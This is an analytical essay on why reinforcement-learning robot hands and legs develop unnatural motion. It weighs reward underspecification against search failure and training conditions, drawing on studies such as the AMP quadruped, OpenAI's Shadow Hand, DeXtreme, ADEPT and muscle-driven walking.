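The ring finger illustrates a general result from *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), which studies how the best policy depends on the reward. Xu aims to explain the behaviour of language models, but the basic theorems apply to any task with a continuous reward that meets a few other standard conditions.

Xu first shows that if the reward changes by at most *δ* at every step, the best achievable return changes by at most *δ*/(1 − *γ*), which is 100*δ* when *γ* = 0.99. But when two actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either of them the only best action. To prove this, Xu raises the value of the favoured action by a tiny amount and works backwards to a reward that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by less than twice the increase.

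Xu also shows how a policy that is optimal for the training reward can fall short on the true reward. Suppose the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. If the policy sometimes reaches a state where another action would score just as well in training and better on the missing part, it does strictly worse on the true reward than it could. A hand that holds a finger straight for no benefit is an example if the missing part penalizes wear.

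These theorems describe perfectly trained policies, which real training doesn't produce. Returns vary between attempts because the ball and target move. If their standard deviation is 500, the average over a batch of 200 attempts has a standard error of about 35. A wear difference of 2 is much smaller than that, so the algorithm would need many batches to respond to it. A working tie-breaker has to be large enough to affect training and small enough not to distort the task. The theorems as stated also don't cover the relocation reward, because its bonuses jump at 5 and 10 cm. Neither limitation affects the ring finger calculation, which needs only arithmetic.

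Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting randomly, makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward. However, the bonus also makes behaviour more random. An idle finger could jitter constantly instead of holding one posture, and the jitter might look no more natural.

### Why neutral shaping can't express a preference

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of potential-based shaping, the kind that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds this reward whenever an action *a* takes the robot from state *s* to state *s*′:

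*F*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

They proved that adding a shaping reward that fits the formula doesn't change which policies are optimal. They also proved that any shaping reward that doesn't fit it changes the best policy in at least some environment.

The theorem holds because, over an endless episode, the added rewards sum to:

*F*₀ + *γF*₁ + *γ*²*F*₂ + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

The potential of every later state is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the starting state remains. Every policy starts in the same place, so every return shifts by the same amount. Shaping of this form therefore preserves near-optimal policies too, as Klassen (2016) remarks in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The set of *ε*-optimal policies stays the same for every *ε*, and so does how much those policies vary in wear, force or posture.

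Suppose a designer dislikes straight ring fingers and assigns a potential of −5 to any state with one and 0 to all other states. With *γ* = 0.99, straightening the finger adds −4.95 to the reward, each step with the finger still straight adds 0.05, and bending it again adds 5. After discounting, these amounts sum to exactly zero, so they don't discourage the posture, however large the potential is.

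The theorem does not quite hold for fixed-length episodes. If the simulator stops after 200 steps and the finger is still straight, nothing cancels the last potential, and the return is lower by about 0.67. This creates an incentive to bend the finger before the episode ends, but not to keep it bent along the way.

A reward for style must therefore be able to change which policy is best, so it carries the usual risks of reward shaping. Klassen quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A potential-based reward would have penalised it for the half of each circle that led away from the goal.

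The relocation terms aren't potential-based. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares direct and potential-based shaping on a walking robot, explains that direct shaping rewards the current value at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards only improvement. The relocation reward penalises the palm's distance from the ball at every step, so it favours keeping the palm close. But the shaping terms together never add more than 1 per step, compared with 30 for the goal.

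Neutral shaping can still affect which of several tied policies an algorithm learns, because it changes the starting point of the search. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is.

Cloning demonstrations before reinforcement learning also moves the starting point without changing the reward. If human-like policies already belong to the *ε*-optimal set, training that starts among them can gain little return by moving away. This would explain why Zhu and colleagues' claw moved more gently after demonstrations, and why DAPG's motion remained natural after the demonstration term had faded. Alternatively, the human-like policies may have had lower returns, and training may have ended before the hand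 drifted away from them. DAPG needed only 52 batches on the relocation task, so the published results don't exclude this. Continuing the training for several hundred batches would show whether the natural motion lasts.

### A measurement on legs

The clearest measurement of an unstated quantity comes from a four-legged robot. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained it in simulation to follow commands for speed and turning. The task reward was:

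*r* = *w*₁ exp(−speed error) + *w*₂ exp(−turning error)

Each part reaches its maximum when the error is zero. Neither mentions how the legs should move.

Escontrela and colleagues compared three rewards. The first was the task reward alone. The second, from earlier work, added 13 hand-written terms for things like motor torque, sudden changes of command and heavy contact with the ground. They note that most of these terms exist to suppress behaviour that an underspecified reward allows. The third combined the task reward with a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd's recorded motion.

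The style reward comes from a second neural network, called a discriminator, which looks at pairs of successive states. During training it learns to output 1 for pairs from the dog recordings, after adjustment for the robot's shape, and −1 for pairs from the robot. If its output is *D*, the robot earns:

*r*<sub>style</sub> = max[0, 1 − 0.25(*D* − 1)²]

A movement earns 1 if the discriminator classifies it as the dog's, and 0 if the discriminator confidently classifies it as the robot's. The method is called adversarial because both networks train together, so the discriminator has to find subtler differences as the robot's motion becomes more dog-like. The robot doesn't have to copy any particular recording, and it can move at speeds that the dog never used.

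The unstated quantity was the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by weight times speed. A lower cost means less energy for the same distance. In each cell of the table, the first number is the robot's average speed in metres per second and the second is its cost of transport:

| Commanded speed | Task reward only | With hand-written terms | With dog-based style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
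| 0.4 | 0.42; **14.03** | 0.41; **1.54** | 0.36; **1.07** |
| 0.8 | 0.82; **8.00** | 0.88; **1.37** | 0.77; **0.93** |
| 1.2 | 1.22; **6.05** | 1.28; **1.40** | 1.11; **1.02** |
| 1.6 | 1.61; **5.18** | 1.67; **1.41** | 1.52; **1.12** |

All three policies kept fairly close to the commanded speed, but the one trained on the task reward alone used about 5 to 13 times as much energy per distance as the dog-based one. It moved by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques. Its power per unit of weight, calculated from its energy use and speed, rose by only about 40% as its speed almost quadrupled, so most of the power evidently went into the vibration.

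Search failure is an unlikely explanation for the vibration. At the average speeds in the table, the task-only policy received about 98% or 99% of the maximum possible speed reward, so a better search could have increased that part of the reward very little.

It is harder to tell whether the reward was underspecified or slightly misspecified. By the same calculation, the dog-based policy earned between 91% and 97%, so the violent gait scored 1% to 7% higher. If *ε* is 7%, the two policies count as nearly tied on speed, but a much smaller *ε* would exclude the dog-like gait. These figures ignore turning and moment-to-moment changes in speed. They also understate what a gentle gait could earn, because the dog-based policy was trained for style as well as speed.

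The best evidence that different gaits can tie on the task reward comes from the slowest commanded speed. There, the policy trained with hand-written reward terms tracked the speed slightly better than the task-only policy and used about a ninth of the energy. So a lower-energy gait that matched the commanded speed at least as well on average was possible, but the task reward did not favor it.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that a small nudge is enough. Escontrela and colleagues gave the style reward a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35, and the resulting policy ran 4% to 10% slower than commanded. They didn't report how much of the energy saving a much lighter style reward would have achieved. But a few seconds of recorded motion also led the robot to change gait with speed, much as animals do. It switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed jumped from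 1 to 2 metres per second, though nobody had written a reward for changing gait.

Escontrela and colleagues found that the vibrating gait also exploited inaccurate physics in the simulator. They considered it too violent to try on a real robot, so its speeds and costs come from simulation alone. The reward did nothing to discourage vibration, but with accurate physics, the same foot movements might not have carried the robot forward at the commanded speed, and the policy would then have fallen outside the *ε*-optimal set.

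## The case that the search and the training conditions are to blame

The four-legged robot's vibrating gait depended on inaccurate physics in its simulator. According to a rival view, strange motion typically has this kind of cause. The argument is that natural motion works well, so a reward for the task alone would usually produce it if engineers trained robots for long enough in realistic and varied physics.

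This view makes two separate claims. One is that the search failed to find a natural motion that would have scored higher. The other is that the training conditions, such as the range of objects, weights and friction in the simulator, led to the unnatural motion. Expected return is averaged over those conditions, so changing them can change which policy is best even when the reward formula stays the same.

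### Human grasps without human data

The best evidence for the rival view comes from OpenAI. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a Shadow Hand to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation. After each success the simulator set a new target. The episode ended when the hand dropped the block, spent eight seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The reward at each step was:

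*r*ₜ = *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁

Here *d*ₜ is the angle in radians between the block's orientation and the target orientation. The reward function also added 5 when the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target and subtracted 20 when the hand dropped the block.

Suppose the block starts 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, from its target. By the time the hand succeeds, the step rewards add up to between 1.17 and 1.57, whatever route the block took. The step reward is therefore very close to neutral shaping with −*d* as the potential, and has little effect on which way of turning the block is best. The reward includes no term for the fingers or the palm.

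The physics, on the other hand, was demanding. At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplied the normal value of each property by a random factor:

| Property | Range of the factor |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Mass of the block and of the parts of the hand | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 |

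It also shifted the joint limits and the direction of gravity, added noise to the sensors, delayed some motor commands and occasionally pushed the block. Learning the task under these conditions took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with 3 years in the unvaried simulator. The most similar task in the 2017 experiment, turning a pen, took 96 hours with the shaped reward.

The trained hand used six grasps from a standard classification of human grasps, including the tip pinch, the tripod and the power grasp. It moved its fingers one at a time to new positions on the block and used gravity to help move the block. When it pivoted the block between two fingers, it mostly used the last segment of each finger, as adults do, whereas young children tend to use segments nearer the palm. The researchers used no demonstrations and did not reward any of these behaviors.

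The hand also departed from human habit in precise grips, where it tended to use its little finger and a person would use the index or middle finger. The Shadow Hand's little finger has one more joint than its index, middle and ring fingers, which may make it the most useful of the four. A policy that copied people would probably have favoured the index finger. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that their system can rediscover human grasps and adapt them to the robot hand.

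It's less clear that the varied physics produced the human-like grasps. Policies trained without it reached a median of 0 targets in a row on the real robot, compared with 13 for the full version. But the researchers compared only the number of targets and didn't describe how the other policies held the block. The task may also matter. None of the odd motions that Rajeswaran and colleagues illustrated came from the pen task. Turning an object within the hand keeps several fingers busy, so it allows less odd motion than carrying a ball does.

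Locking the wrist's up-and-down joint did change how the hand moved. The researchers tried this because the hand often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, and because the wrist joint that carried the most load was also the part that broke most often. The policy trained with the joint locked seemed to handle the block "much more deliberately", often with the human grasps, and its median on the real robot was 28.5 targets. It had started from an already trained policy, so the extra practice may have helped, but the reward was the same.

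### What varied physics does to a fragile grip

Suppose the hand can hold the block in two ways. A firm grip works at any friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal, while a light pinch slips below 0.9. If friction is always normal, both grips hold and earn the same return. If the simulator draws friction evenly from that range, the pinch slips in a third of episodes. Each slip reduces the return by 20, plus whatever the hand would have earned from later targets, so the firm grip now earns a clearly higher return on average.

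Varying the physics has made the firm grip earn more reward than grips it had tied with, without any change to the reward formula. If a person would also choose the firm grip, the motion will look more natural. But the variation favours any grip that works on slippery blocks, whether or not it looks human.

Results from a second robot suggest that this distinction matters. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) trained a four-fingered Allegro Hand on a similar task. Their best policies used automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of each property while the policy does well at the edge of that range and narrows it when the policy does badly. The range for the block's friction widened from 0.3 to 0.9 times normal at the start to 0.01 to 1.6 times normal at the end. On the real robot, these policies averaged 21 to 28 targets in a row, depending on the policy and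 the day, while policies with hand-set ranges averaged 10 to 15.

The best policy with hand-set ranges nevertheless moved slightly more naturally and smoothly than the policies trained on wider ranges, which tended to enclose the block in a cage of fingers and hide it from the cameras. Caging makes sense if the block might have almost no friction, but a person wouldn't usually turn a block that way. Handa and colleagues report this difference as an informal observation that they hadn't tested rigorously, but it counts against any simple rule that broader training makes motion more natural.

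They also found that policies trained with the same ranges but different random seeds varied a good deal on the real robot. They suspect a "null space" of policies that perform alike in simulation but differently in reality. If so, even extreme variation in the physics did not fully determine which policy training produced, much like what D'Amour and colleagues found for predictive models.

### How a policy gets stuck

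A policy is at a local optimum if every small change makes it worse, although a very different policy would do better. Dense rewards can create local optima, because the reward for partial progress can exceed the expected reward from a risky attempt to finish.

The reward in the Allegro experiment provides an example. It pays 1/(*d* + 0.1) at every step and 250 for bringing the block within 0.1 radians of the target. Holding the block still at 0.11 radians earns about 4.8 a step. After a success, the next target might be 2 radians away, where the same term pays only 0.5. If the hand turns the block at a steady rate, it averages about 1.2 a step on the way. Even with the bonus, it must reach each target within about 70 steps, or 2.4 seconds, to earn more than it would by holding the block just short of one target. (This ignores discounting and the reward's smaller terms.)

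A clumsy policy could therefore get the most reward by stopping short, although the policies that Handa and colleagues trained evidently got past this stage. The OpenAI reward doesn't have this problem, because it is zero while the hand holds the block still.

That trap prevents success, so it can't explain why a policy succeeds with an unnatural motion. For that, the policy has to get stuck on one working grip when another would get a higher return. In the relocation task, suppose an odd grip brings the ball to its target at step 100, for a return of about 3,100, and a natural grip gets it there ten steps sooner, for about 3,400. A grip halfway between the two drops the ball half the time and gets a return of about 1,550. Training changes the policy in small steps, and every small step away from the odd grip lowers the return, so the policy keeps that grip. More training of the same kind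 may not change it.

Researchers often blame distance terms for such traps. According to *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning*, rewards for individual fingertip distances often leave policies in local optima. The paper cites the experiment by Rajeswaran and colleagues, but that experiment used the distance from the palm, and its main algorithm reached a high success rate on all four tasks.

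The paper's experiment doesn't isolate distance terms either. The hand's reward increases with the number of points where the hand touches the object, up to seven, as long as the palm is close and there are at least three contacts. The complete system lifted objects in 81.4% of simulated attempts, compared with 13.2% for a single policy that commanded the joints directly. Most of the improvement came with a separate controller that keeps the joints within their limits and avoids collisions. With this controller, a single policy for the arm and hand succeeded 80.9% of the time. The arm's reward still included the palm's distance from the object, although that term stopped increasing once the palm was near enough.

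The brick-flipping arm of Popov and colleagues is a more convincing case of the search getting stuck, since stacking would probably have brought far more reward. But better exploration doesn't always remove odd behavior. The robot that Yin and colleagues trained still flipped its drawer over, even with varied starting points to help it explore.

### Two ways to hold a peg

A more recent experiment comes closer to separating these explanations. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms with multi-fingered hands to pick up a peg from a table, turn it upright and insert it into a hole. Some policies learned this task from scratch. Others first practised picking up simple shapes, such as cylinders and cones, and moving them to random positions and orientations, then continued training on the peg. Neither group had demonstrations.

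The policies trained from scratch held the peg strangely. Some used only the index and little fingers, while others curled their fingers fully, with just one wrapped around the peg. The pretrained policies wrapped several fingers around it, as a person might. The researchers illustrated both groups at the highest difficulty level, so the policies with odd grips had also reached the full insertion task.

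Lee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to where the search began. Pretraining put the policy among natural grasps, and later training changed it only slightly. But they also note that the insertion reward doesn't constrain the grasp, so both natural and unnatural grasps can satisfy it. On their account, the reward was underspecified and the starting point determined which kind of grasp the policy ended up with.

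The search from scratch was poor. The training had 50 difficulty levels, and most of the ten runs from scratch stalled well below level 6, while all five runs with the full pretraining method reached level 50. The odd grips may have earned less reward than the natural ones, and the policies that used them may also have been stuck.

To judge the comparison, it helps to know what each group was rewarded for. In the peg task, both had the same reward:

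*r* = exp(−10 *d*<sub>hand</sub>) + 5 exp(−15 *e*)

Here *d*<sub>hand</sub> is the distance in metres from the object to whichever tracked part of the hand is farthest away. The error *e* measures how far the object is from its target position and orientation. The general task used a different reward:

*r* = exp(−10 *d*<sub>hand</sub>) + 5*g* exp(−*αe*) + 0.01*g*

*α* rises from 15 to 30 during training. The important difference is *g*, which is 1 when the thumb and at least one other finger are each pressing on the object with more than 1 newton of force, and 0 otherwise. A hand that held the object perfectly in place could get a reward of up to 6.01 per step if it used its thumb and another finger, but at most 1 if it used only its index and little fingers.

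The pretraining reward therefore strongly discouraged one of the odd grips that appeared in training from scratch, even though it contained no recorded human motion. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because the thumb and one finger would have satisfied the condition, and the pretrained hands used more fingers. Practice with 16 shapes of varying size may have favoured a fuller grip.

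The term for the farthest part of the hand also slightly favours a closed hand. With the peg in place, moving that part from 12 cm to 10 cm away adds about 0.07 per step, or roughly 1% of the reward. But getting the peg into place one step sooner can add almost 5, about as much as 75 steps of the tighter grip. Small differences in speed or reliability could easily outweigh the grip's direct effect on the reward.

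The low-level controller probably doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues place a "geometric fabric" between the policy and the motors, a set of equations that slows sudden movements, steers the joints away from their limits and prevents collisions. It also draws the moving hand towards a posture with curled fingers, without determining where the fingers come to rest. Lee and colleagues describe this controller as part of the whole framework and don't mention a different one for training from scratch.

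Varied physics alone didn't produce a natural grip either. The policies trained from scratch also went through the schedule of increasingly varied conditions, and those that reached the most varied ones still gripped the peg oddly. The pretrained policies also had more varied objects, the thumb condition and much more practice. Lee and colleagues tested which parts of the later training mattered, but they didn't report pretraining without the thumb condition. That experiment, or training from scratch with the condition added, would show how much of the natural grip came from the reward.

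### Walking with effort and pain

Effort could also lead to natural motion without demonstrations. People tend to move economically, so a simulated body with realistic muscles might learn to move like a person simply by saving effort. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, tried this on four models of the human body with between 18 and 90 muscles. Their reward had three parts:

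*r* = speed − effort − pain

The speed part rises to its maximum at 1.2 metres per second and stays there, so moving faster adds nothing to it. The effort part penalises muscle activity, sudden changes in the signals to the muscles and the number of muscles in use. The pain part penalises pressing a joint against its limit and landing on a foot with a force above 1.2 times the body's weight.

All four models learned to walk in a broadly human way. Their movement stayed within one standard deviation of human recordings for 67% and 73% of each stride in the two simpler models, and for 50% and 43% in the two with 80 or more muscles. An established controller based on human reflexes scored 68% on the simplest model. On uneven ground, which the learned policies had never encountered, the simplest model walked an average of 10.4 metres with its learned policy and 2.5 metres with the reflex controller.

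The result shows that a reward can produce fairly natural walking without the policy seeing human motion, but not that penalising effort alone is enough. Without the pain terms, the body could save effort by bending its knees too far backwards and resting on the joint limits. A better search would only have found this solution sooner. Schumacher and colleagues also tried other energy penalties, which sometimes reduced muscle activity but made the motion less human. They suspect that saving energy isn't enough when the learning algorithm is as flexible as reinforcement learning. No version of the reward with parts removed produced human-like, low-effort walking in all four models.

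Human recordings also influenced the results. The researchers chose the weights of the effort and pain terms by comparing the resulting walks with the recordings. For the published comparison, they picked the most human-like version of each model's policy from ten training runs. Both choices used information about human walking that the three-part reward doesn't contain by itself.

Reaching an economical walk depended on the search as well as the reward. A strong effort penalty from the start made learning collapse, so the training program raised the penalty only while the body was walking well and lowered it when performance fell.

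### Preferences outside the task reward

These experiments avoid demonstrations, but their designers still influenced how the robot or simulated body moved:

| Experiment | Choices that affect the manner of moving |
|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues, block in a Shadow Hand | varied friction and mass; smoothed motor commands; a locked wrist joint in one version |
| Handa and colleagues, block in an Allegro Hand | varied physics; smoothed commands; penalties for large commands, sudden changes and fast joints |
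| Lee and colleagues, peg insertion | thumb contact in pretraining; a controller that limits acceleration and favours curled fingers |
| Schumacher and colleagues, walking | effort and pain penalties, with weights chosen to match human walking |

A defender of the underspecification view can say that the designers kept the preferences but moved them from the task reward into the physics, the controller or an extra penalty. The OpenAI team smoothed the motor commands because abrupt changes could damage a real robot. They could have expressed the same preference as a penalty for abrupt commands, as Handa and colleagues did.

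This reply is strongest for choices that the designer could have made differently. For example, handling a peg doesn't require the thumb, and the task of walking doesn't determine how heavily to penalize a sore knee. The reply is weaker for facts about the robot and its surroundings, such as the varying friction of real blocks and the limits of real joints. A simulator that leaves these out is inaccurate, and correcting it is different from expressing a preference about motion. If every correction to the physics counted as a preference, no experiment could count against the underspecification view.

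Some training conditions reflect both uncertainty about the robot and the designer's priorities. The range of friction in the OpenAI experiment partly reflected uncertainty about the real robot, but averaging over that range also determined how much performance on an ordinary block the hand would give up to hold a slippery one. A designer who cared only about ordinary blocks would choose a narrower range and might get a different grip.

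Much of the human-like detail in the OpenAI results came from the task and the mechanics of the hand, since none of the hand experiments specified a tripod grasp or a pinch. The rival view is right that a designer doesn't have to describe natural motion in full. But the caging fingers and the bent-back knees show that robustness and economy can also lead to unnatural motion.

### Comparing returns under the same reward

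The most direct way to settle the matter is to score a natural motion and an odd one with the same dense reward. Knox and colleagues proposed a similar comparison for self-driving cars. For a robot hand, it could work like this:

1. Train a policy on the dense reward alone until its return stops rising, and check that its motion looks odd to independent observers.
2. Train a second policy for the same hand to move naturally, using demonstrations or a style reward. Then improve its return as far as possible while keeping the motion natural.
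3. Score both policies with the original dense reward, leaving out any reward for style, and use the same starting positions for both.
4. Repeat all three steps with more varied physics.

The second step matters because a raw human recording could score badly just for being slow. Improving the natural policy first separates the reward lost by moving naturally from the reward lost by moving slowly.

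The fourth step separates the search from the training conditions:

| Natural motion's return in narrow physics | Natural motion's return in varied physics | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| higher | higher | the search missed a better motion |
| equal | higher | the reward left the choice open, and varied physics favours the natural motion |
| equal | equal | the reward is underspecified, and varied physics doesn't help |
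| lower | higher | the odd motion took advantage of the narrow conditions |
| lower | lower | the reward favours the odd motion |

Here "equal" means within the margin *ε* that the designer is willing to ignore. Checking this for a small margin takes many attempts. If returns have a standard deviation of 500, then 5,000 attempts with each policy would estimate the difference in mean return with a standard error of 10, or about 0.3% of a return of 3,100. A modern simulator that runs thousands of hands at once could collect these attempts quickly.

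If the natural motion scores higher in this test, the search missed a better policy. A lower score would not rule that out, because another natural motion that nobody has found might score higher. Researchers could look for one by continuing to train the natural policy on the dense reward alone. If its return rises as its motion becomes stranger, the reward is probably the cause. If its return rises and it still moves naturally, natural motion can score higher than the first comparison showed.

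The closest thing to a result is the rough estimate that the violent gait of Escontrela and colleagues' four-legged robot scored slightly higher than the dog-like one.

For hands, neither Rajeswaran and colleagues nor the OpenAI team reported such a comparison. Lee and colleagues didn't either, although they already have most of what it requires, because they trained policies with natural grips and policies with odd ones on the same peg with the same reward. If the wrapped grip earns clearly more reward, the policies trained from scratch were stuck on a worse solution. If the two grips earn about the same, the reward doesn't favor either one, and the difference in grip came from pretraining.

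## Whether strange motion is a fault at all

Comparing the returns of natural and odd motions matters only if the natural motion is worth having. Some roboticists doubt that it is. A robot hand differs from a human hand in its joints, motors and skin, so the motion that suits it best may look odd to people. On this view, a designer should judge a hand only by how well it does its job.

### Hands unlike human ones

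Engineers already build hands for which "moving like a person" has no clear meaning. A team at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, described one in *Nature Communications* in 2026. According to EPFL's *Reversible, detachable robotic hand redefines dexterity*, it can have up to six identical fingers, any two of which can pinch an object together. Its palm and back are interchangeable, so it can hold objects on both sides. It can also detach from its arm and crawl on its fingers to reach something. In tests reported in Euronews' *This robotic hand crawls away, grabs objects and reattaches* (2026), it fetched up to three objects in sequence before reattaching.

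This hand can reproduce most of the usual human grasps with five fingers, and with more it can do some jobs alone that usually take two human hands, such as unscrewing the cap of a large bottle. A reward for human-like movement would discourage much of what makes the design useful.

But most of the odd motions in dispute come from hands with a more familiar shape. The 2017 hammer grips appeared on a five-fingered hand that could also hold the hammer in a more human way, so the hand's shape didn't force them.

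*Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case against human likeness. It reviews 125 papers on what robot hands can do and finds that simple mechanisms can handle difficult tasks. One gripper with two fingers and a single motor controlled three of an object's degrees of freedom by pressing the object against its surroundings. Three other hands controlled all six with four motors each. Even people can rotate round objects further with two or three fingers than with more, so a grip that leaves some fingers out isn't necessarily bad.

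Fabisch and colleagues conclude that manipulating an object within the hand doesn't benefit from a human-like design, but their data don't establish this. Among 30 hands that performed one type of in-hand manipulation, the number of motors correlated at 0.40 with the degrees of freedom controlled, just short of statistical significance. Researchers also rarely tested the most complex hands to their limits. Across all 93 hands in the review, those with more fingers, joints and motors performed a wider range of tasks.

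*MCR-Bionic Hand* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that a human-like structure is worth copying when it changes how the hand moves, makes contact or stays stable. The paper describes a robot hand with artificial muscles and with bones and ligaments modelled on human ones. The hand's tendons link the wrist to the fingers, so moving the wrist helps shape the grasp. The paper's criterion could also apply to motion, making a human grip worth copying if it does something useful on the robot.

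### When copying people fails

Robot hands that look human don't always move like human hands. *DexMachina* (2025) compares several robot hands trained on the same recordings of people. The hands with fewer motors looked more human but learned less human-like strategies, because their size and joints often prevented them from following the recordings. The larger Allegro Hand looked less human but was "surprisingly capable", since its long fingers held objects steadily.

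*Dex-One2Many* (2026) reports a similar result with training based on a single human video. The training specified the task but not the grasp. Different robot hands learned different grasps for the same doll, can or stamp, and a hand sometimes changed its grasp when the object's position changed.

Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the clearest recent case of a non-human strategy doing better in *UniBYD*. They trained grippers and hands with two, three or five fingers, starting from human demonstrations converted to each robot. One task was to pick up a mug. A competing method copied the human grip, with three fingers through the handle, but the robot's fingers were too wide and the mug fell. The *UniBYD* policy put two fingers through the handle, pinched it with the thumb and index finger, and braced the mug with the little finger.

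Their method first rewards the policy for imitating the person. During this stage, the simulator blends the demonstrated actions with the policy's own and helps to support the object. Once the policy succeeds often enough, the imitation reward fades and a reward for completing the task takes over. The table shows success rates in simulation for three versions:

| Hand | Imitation reward only | Imitation reward with early guidance | Full method |
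|---|---|---|---|
| Two-finger gripper | 25% | 67% | 78% |
| Three-finger hand | 20% | 51% | 72% |
| One five-finger hand | 14% | 55% | 86% |
| Two five-finger hands | 33% | 43% | 58% |

For one five-finger hand, adding the task reward to plain imitation raised success from 14% to 63%. Much of the original failure came from copying people badly, since early guidance alone, which made the imitation more accurate, raised success to 55%. The gain from the task reward is therefore not decisive evidence for non-human strategies. The rise from 55% to 86% with the full method is better evidence that the robot benefits from departing from the human motion, although that method also encouraged more exploration.

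The experiment also doesn't show that designers can do without human data, because every policy started from it. *ART* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a two-jawed gripper. Its human data concern which parts of an object to touch. Using these data directly worked in only 58.3% of real-world trials, but combining them with robot data gave better predictions than the robot data alone.

This third position is strongest for the mug, because the human grip doesn't work on that hand and a different one is therefore justified. The little-finger grip that OpenAI's hand preferred also has a plausible mechanical reason. An idle finger that sticks out has no such reason, and neither does a hand that shakes the ball it is holding. Being different from a human doesn't excuse these motions unless they help the robot. A designer can check by changing the motion and seeing whether the hand does any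 worse.

### Six preferences in one word

To say whether a motion is worse, the designer has to decide what "worse" means. People who call a motion unnatural may have any of several complaints in mind, and each calls for a different measurement:

| What the designer may want | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Motion that looks plausible | ratings from people who don't know how the robot was trained |
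| Safety near people | force and pressure on a person or dummy, and how readily the hand yields |
| Low peak forces and safe joint angles | largest contact force and joint torque, and distance from the joint limits |
| Low wear | motor temperature, and breakages per hour of use |
| Low energy use | energy per completed task |
| Robustness | success and drops when the object, friction or starting position changes |

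Only the first of these depends on human opinion. A motion can also do well on one measure and badly on another.

### What observers prefer

Some tasks require natural-looking motion. A robot that reaches someone's hand by a strange route makes contact but doesn't give a good handshake. *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction*, by Christen, Stevšić and Hilliges, studies such tasks with a simulated Shadow Hand. The robot learned to shake hands, clap hands and touch index fingers with a second hand.

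All the policies received a reward for the right final pose and contacts, which the researchers took from recordings of people. Some also received a reward for following the recorded movement on the way there. This extra reward made no significant difference to the success rate, so any benefit had to be in how the motion looked. The preferences of the study's 116 observers depended on the movement and on whether the imitating robot performed it smoothly:

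| Movement | Imitation looked more natural | No difference | Imitation looked less natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clap | 94% | 3% | 2% |
| Hand clap, jerky | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| Handshake | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Handshake, jerky | 21% | 13% | 66% |
| Finger touch | 25% | 54% | 21% |

The imitating robot made a characteristic movement before the clap, and most people preferred its motion even when it was jerky. For the handshake, jerkiness reversed the preference. Observers therefore seem to care about at least two things, smoothness and resemblance to a familiar gesture, and which matters more depends on the task. For the finger touch, most people saw no difference, so a designer would gain little from the extra reward.

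In *DexTaG*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people about grasps. The researchers recorded people handling a marker pen and a hammer while wearing a glove with pressure sensors. They then rewarded a simulated robot hand for touching the tool with the same parts of the hand as the person had. They compared this policy with one that had no such reward and another whose reward inferred contact from the recorded distance between finger and object.

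Eleven people chose the most natural grasp of the pen in each of 15 sets of images. Of the 165 votes, 55.8% went to the full method, 24.2% to the policy without the touch reward and 20.0% to the policy with inferred contacts. Random choices would have given each about a third. The sets included only recordings for which all three policies got at least halfway through the task, which probably showed the weaker policies at their best.

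The result is limited evidence that the touch reward made the grasps look more human. A few people all judged the same 15 sets, so their 165 votes are not independent. Each image also showed a single moment, so a shaking hand could have looked the same as a steady one.

The full method also completed more of the pen task, averaging 87.5% of each recording, compared with 48.6% for inferred contacts and 24.7% without the touch reward. But the touch reward helped the hand pick up the pen as well as shaping its grasp, so the experiment doesn't show that natural grasps caused the better performance. The policy without the touch reward was the least successful, yet it received slightly more votes than the policy with inferred contacts, a difference of only seven.

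Fabisch and colleagues warn that human-like hands may be counterproductive around people because of the uncanny valley, the unease many people feel at something that looks almost human. Their warning is about how a hand looks, and they didn't test whether it also applies to how a hand moves.

### Force, joint limits and safety

A video doesn't show how hard a hand is squeezing. In the handshake study, Christen and colleagues mention that the forces on the partner's hand were in the normal range for a handshake, but they didn't investigate force in detail. They also left out compliance, which is how readily the robot yields when pushed or pulled. In training, the partner's hand was simulated and stayed still. Their ratings therefore can't establish that the robot would be safe with a person who suddenly pulled away.

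Designers can limit force without making the motion look human, because many different postures would satisfy a force limit. Yang and colleagues, for example, ended a training episode if the robot pressed too hard on the table, and lowered the limit from 500 to 50 newtons as training went on.

Human-like motion can even make it harder to stay within a robot's limits. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, warns that human motion transferred to a robot may look plausible but exceed what the robot can do, or fail to hold the object securely. A finger angle comfortable for a person may be at the end of a robot joint's range.

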